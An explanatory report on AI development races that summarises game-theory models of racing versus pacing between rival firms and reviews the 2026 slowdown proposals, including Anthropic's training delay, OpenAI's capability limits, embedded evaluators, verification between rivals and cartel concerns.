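American companies may be in an assurance game with one another while the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Enmity makes losing to a rival worse, and it is probably greater between the two governments than between Anthropic and Google.

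### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, show that the same two firms can end up racing or slowing down depending on how dangerous the technology is. At every moment, each firm in their model chooses a speed of development, from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily at a rate *g* that is some fraction of the maximum speed.

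There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen, and the risk may grow the further the firm goes past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

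The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing worth as much to a firm as it actually is. There are three possibilities:

- **Only racing**, if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β). When both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by exactly this amount. If the hazard is lower, the extra growth is worth the danger to them, and they cannot keep each other at the threshold permanently.
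- **Both racing and pacing**, if it is between that value and (1 − *g*) × α. Both firms would be better off keeping to the threshold, but neither wants to slow down if the other never will.
- **Only pacing**, if it is above (1 − *g*) × α. A leader at the threshold then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The next table uses the paper's example values, α = 2 and β = 1. The hazards are per unit of time, and the unit is arbitrary.

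| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Only racing | Both racing and pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of maximum development speed | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 75% | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| 90% | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. A greater hazard also favours pacing because firms then lose more by racing. The middle range is wider when β is larger, meaning each firm's progress takes more business from the other. If neither firm's progress hurt the other, the middle range would disappear, and the firms would pace whenever pacing was better for both.

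In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 50%, the effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm is slightly ahead. The leader can race, which is worth 0.345 per unit of its present profit, or slow to the threshold and wait for its rival to draw level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again and gets 0.340 in total. If the rival also keeps to the threshold, the leader gets about 0.370, as calculated for this reference from the paper's formulas. Slowing down risks a small loss for a larger gain, so the leader should do it if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will follow.

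This low figure depends on the example's assumptions that the lead is small and that the leader can see at once whether its rival has followed. But it is evidence against the idea that a company must be sure its rivals will follow before it slows down at all. A short, reversible slowdown lets the company find out what they will do while losing little.

Pacing also means the leader loses its lead, because in the paper's pacing equilibrium the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. A careful developer might hate to accept that. In the model the loss doesn't matter, because neither firm poses any danger once both keep to the threshold, but a real agreement could fail after the less careful developer has caught up.

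The firms also have to start slowing down early enough, because rivals that put off an agreement may lose their reason to make one. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever. If it paused, it would still face the danger of the systems it has already built until safety caught up, and it would earn less in the meantime.

The model's simplifications matter for AI. In the model, safety progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do, but real firms could assign more staff to it, and newer AI systems might help or hinder it. The model also treats both firms as equally dangerous. Each firm considers only its own lost profits in a disaster, which makes the model pessimistic if real firms' leaders care about anyone else.

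The firms in the model also agree about the hazard, but real developers don't. A firm that believes the hazard is below the lower cutoff will expect to do better by racing, however worried its rival is. President Trump, who said the warnings concerned things that "won't happen", would race in this model even if he always kept his promises. In that case, evidence about the danger would do more to bring about an agreement than any inspection system.

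### Progress that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In reality, companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a delay between building a system and releasing it, and the rival first sees the system on release. Each firm keeps to the threshold as long as it believes the other has done so and races once it finds out otherwise, so the threat of a future race keeps both slow.

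A delay weakens that threat, because a firm that secretly goes at full speed builds up a lead before its rival can react, and keeps the lead afterwards. If the hazard is low, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay is. In between, they can sustain it up to some maximum delay. With the same example values and a constant hazard, that maximum is about seven times as long for a hazard of 0.9 as for 0.6. So the less dangerous the firms think the technology is, the sooner each needs to know what the other is building.

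This gives a company a selfish reason to admit inspectors. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators such as METR, who would track a company's internal research and in effect shorten the delay. A company that lets rivals see its progress gives up the chance to cheat, but it may gain a slowdown that is worth more to it.

*Racing to Ruin*, which they finished about two months earlier, instead assumes that each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. It also assumes that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, so the danger disappears when both firms have stopped.

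If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop without a treaty or a regulator. They will do so no later than the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit a firm would get from going a little further while its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, as the only one still advancing, will also prefer to stop.

Rivals that slow down together may still stop much too late for everyone else. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3%, the firms might continue until the risk of disaster reached 3% a month. If that risk had risen steadily from zero over two years, the chance of a disaster by then would have been about 30%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms weigh a disaster only against their own profits.

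When news of a stop takes time to arrive, each firm would like to stop second, once it knows the other has stopped. If the news is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the news is fast, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and under a further condition on profits, the firms overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a fanatic that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but with moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Better information can backfire here. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster.

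AI has features of both models. Companies can restart a paused project, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and a swarm of existing agents can do damage without any new research. But if the worst danger comes from training a system more capable than any before it, stopping removes most of that danger, as in *Racing to Ruin*. In both models, restraint is harder when progress is hidden, and firms want restraint only when the danger is considerable.

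### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

AI companies, their employees and governments put forward several ways to slow down or cooperate in 2026, and most of them don't limit speed.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord, September | The companies that signed, voluntarily | None |
| US–China incident hotline, September | No developer | None |
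| Anthropic's own steps, November | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses | A short delay and a 14-day wait |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Frontier developers under American law, if Congress passes it | A longer wait and limits on capability |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | Laboratories that agree to it | Limits on capability, with details to settle |

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Asking for the means to make an agreement seems sensible if hidden progress is the main obstacle. The number of signatures also suggests that many employees would support their company if it slowed down.

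Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in that order. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers now need to study, but he argues that even an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk.

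Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the leaders who agreed within hours and reports that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Washington then called the idea a hoax.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls as well as the outside audits and board oversight. These measures could catch a company that broke its own safety rules, but none limits how fast it develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Even a binding framework would need an additional rule to limit speed.

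The same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and an early warning about a runaway system could help both. But it doesn't oblige either country to slow down, and each government still decides what to report. It may be most useful as practice in sharing awkward information with a rival.

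#### Anthropic's delay and the proposed law

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would slow down a little on its own. It postponed starting to train its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

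After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to Parekh. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement.

Such a wait would slow a developer more as AI did more of its research, which is when Amodei thinks the rule would be most necessary. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model if its newest AI helps throughout, and research goes half as fast with the previous AI. A 14-day wait would add one week, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 30 to 45 days. If the newest AI made research only 20% faster than the previous one, the longer wait would add 10 to 15 days.

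The wait is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the others. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release or a training run. The law would also require embedded evaluators and moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes this last principle as thresholds that block more capable models unless safety improves to match.

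The last principle comes closest to the safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. That principle would require every company to keep to the threshold instead of relying on each to trust the others. But legislators would have to define the threshold, and nobody has a measure of safety that they could compare with a measure of capability.

Anthropic's delay by itself probably does little. In Gan's model, one laboratory that cuts its research to almost nothing achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and Anthropic has only postponed one project by six weeks. The delay may be more valuable as a test of whether others will follow. Constantin notes that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress, so at least one rival was describing the same process as an achievement. It has been five days since the announcement,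 which is too soon to tell whether any rival will match the delay.

A law would be stronger, but it might not pass. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might now cooperate.

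#### OpenAI's proposal

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

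Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that rivals can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and an evaluator could calculate it for an unreleased model without knowing how the company built it.

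Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards. This can make an agent much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

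Limits on computing power might be easier to check, because data centres are hard to hide, but they don't account for better algorithms, which Kaplan writes have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit above that figure wouldn't have slowed them. Several measures together would be harder to game than either perplexity or computing power alone, and the two companies at least agree that they need some measure.

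### Checking that a rival has slowed down

For American companies, embedded evaluators are the most practical method so far. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could confirm that Anthropic hadn't started training its next model before January, because a large training run leaves many traces inside a company.

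The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic lets its staff use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. For example, a tool that helps researchers find errors in a model's reasoning can also help them build a better model. An evaluator would have to understand the research well enough to judge its purpose, or the rule would have to forbid nearly all research with the new model.

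A company could also move forbidden work somewhere evaluators never see, such as a partner's data centre. To catch this, evaluators would probably need access to records of all the company's computing power and some protection for employees who reported a breach. That protection seems especially important given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, one of whom said the dispute was about communicating with METR.

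Inspecting a foreign rival is much harder. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to let American evaluators inspect its offices freely, and an American one would worry that Chinese inspectors might steal its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which means checking whether a rival has kept an agreement, from enforcement, which means penalizing cheating. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for anything stronger.

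Larger penalties can partly make up for weaker inspections. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, a state gains 1 by racing while its rival holds back. If cheating were always punished, a penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to be more than 2, and if they catch a tenth, more than 10. But a state that expects to dominate the world before anyone can punish it won't fear any penalty, so inspectors would have to catch cheating early.

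Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem by having the democracies slow down first. He wants to protect their lead with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, and better security against theft. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The democracies could use some of that time for safety without a promise from China, but a slowdown of a year or two would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

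The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as great as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability, drawing on decades of arms control between rivals that didn't trust each other. It also wants a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. A United Nations process would probably take years, so it might come too late for the systems that worry Amodei most. A coalition can start by itself and still invite others to help design the inspections.

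### Cartels and self-interest

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law restricts such agreements for good reason. Even if no one were safer, companies that agreed to release better models more slowly could save billions on research and face less pressure to cut prices.

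*Cooperating against Catastrophe* can't settle this concern, because in its model development costs nothing and firms earn more when both advance. Those firms would never slow down if AI posed no danger. Real companies spend enormous sums on each new generation of AI, so they might want to slow down together even if they thought it was harmless.

The paper notes that critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Whether it would depends partly on how the rules are designed. A law that requires expensive paperwork from every developer favours companies with large legal departments. Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a ceiling on capability would let smaller competitors catch up with Anthropic while it waited. This would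 work against the leader, as pacing does in the model. A rule that froze each company at its present level would favour the leader and should make people much more suspicious.

Anthropic describes its latest steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which supports Karpf's objection that it could revise them at will. Investors also didn't seem to consider them a great sacrifice. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, although share prices move for many reasons. But a six-week delay is a real sacrifice when rivals are only weeks or months behind, and Amodei is asking for a law that Anthropic couldn't revise.

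He also admits that voluntary restraint is weak. Stanton reports that he thinks a single company that ignored it could endanger everyone, even if most of the others operated safely. Mowshowitz supports his view that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Both conditions would make the law less useful for shielding the companies that asked for it.
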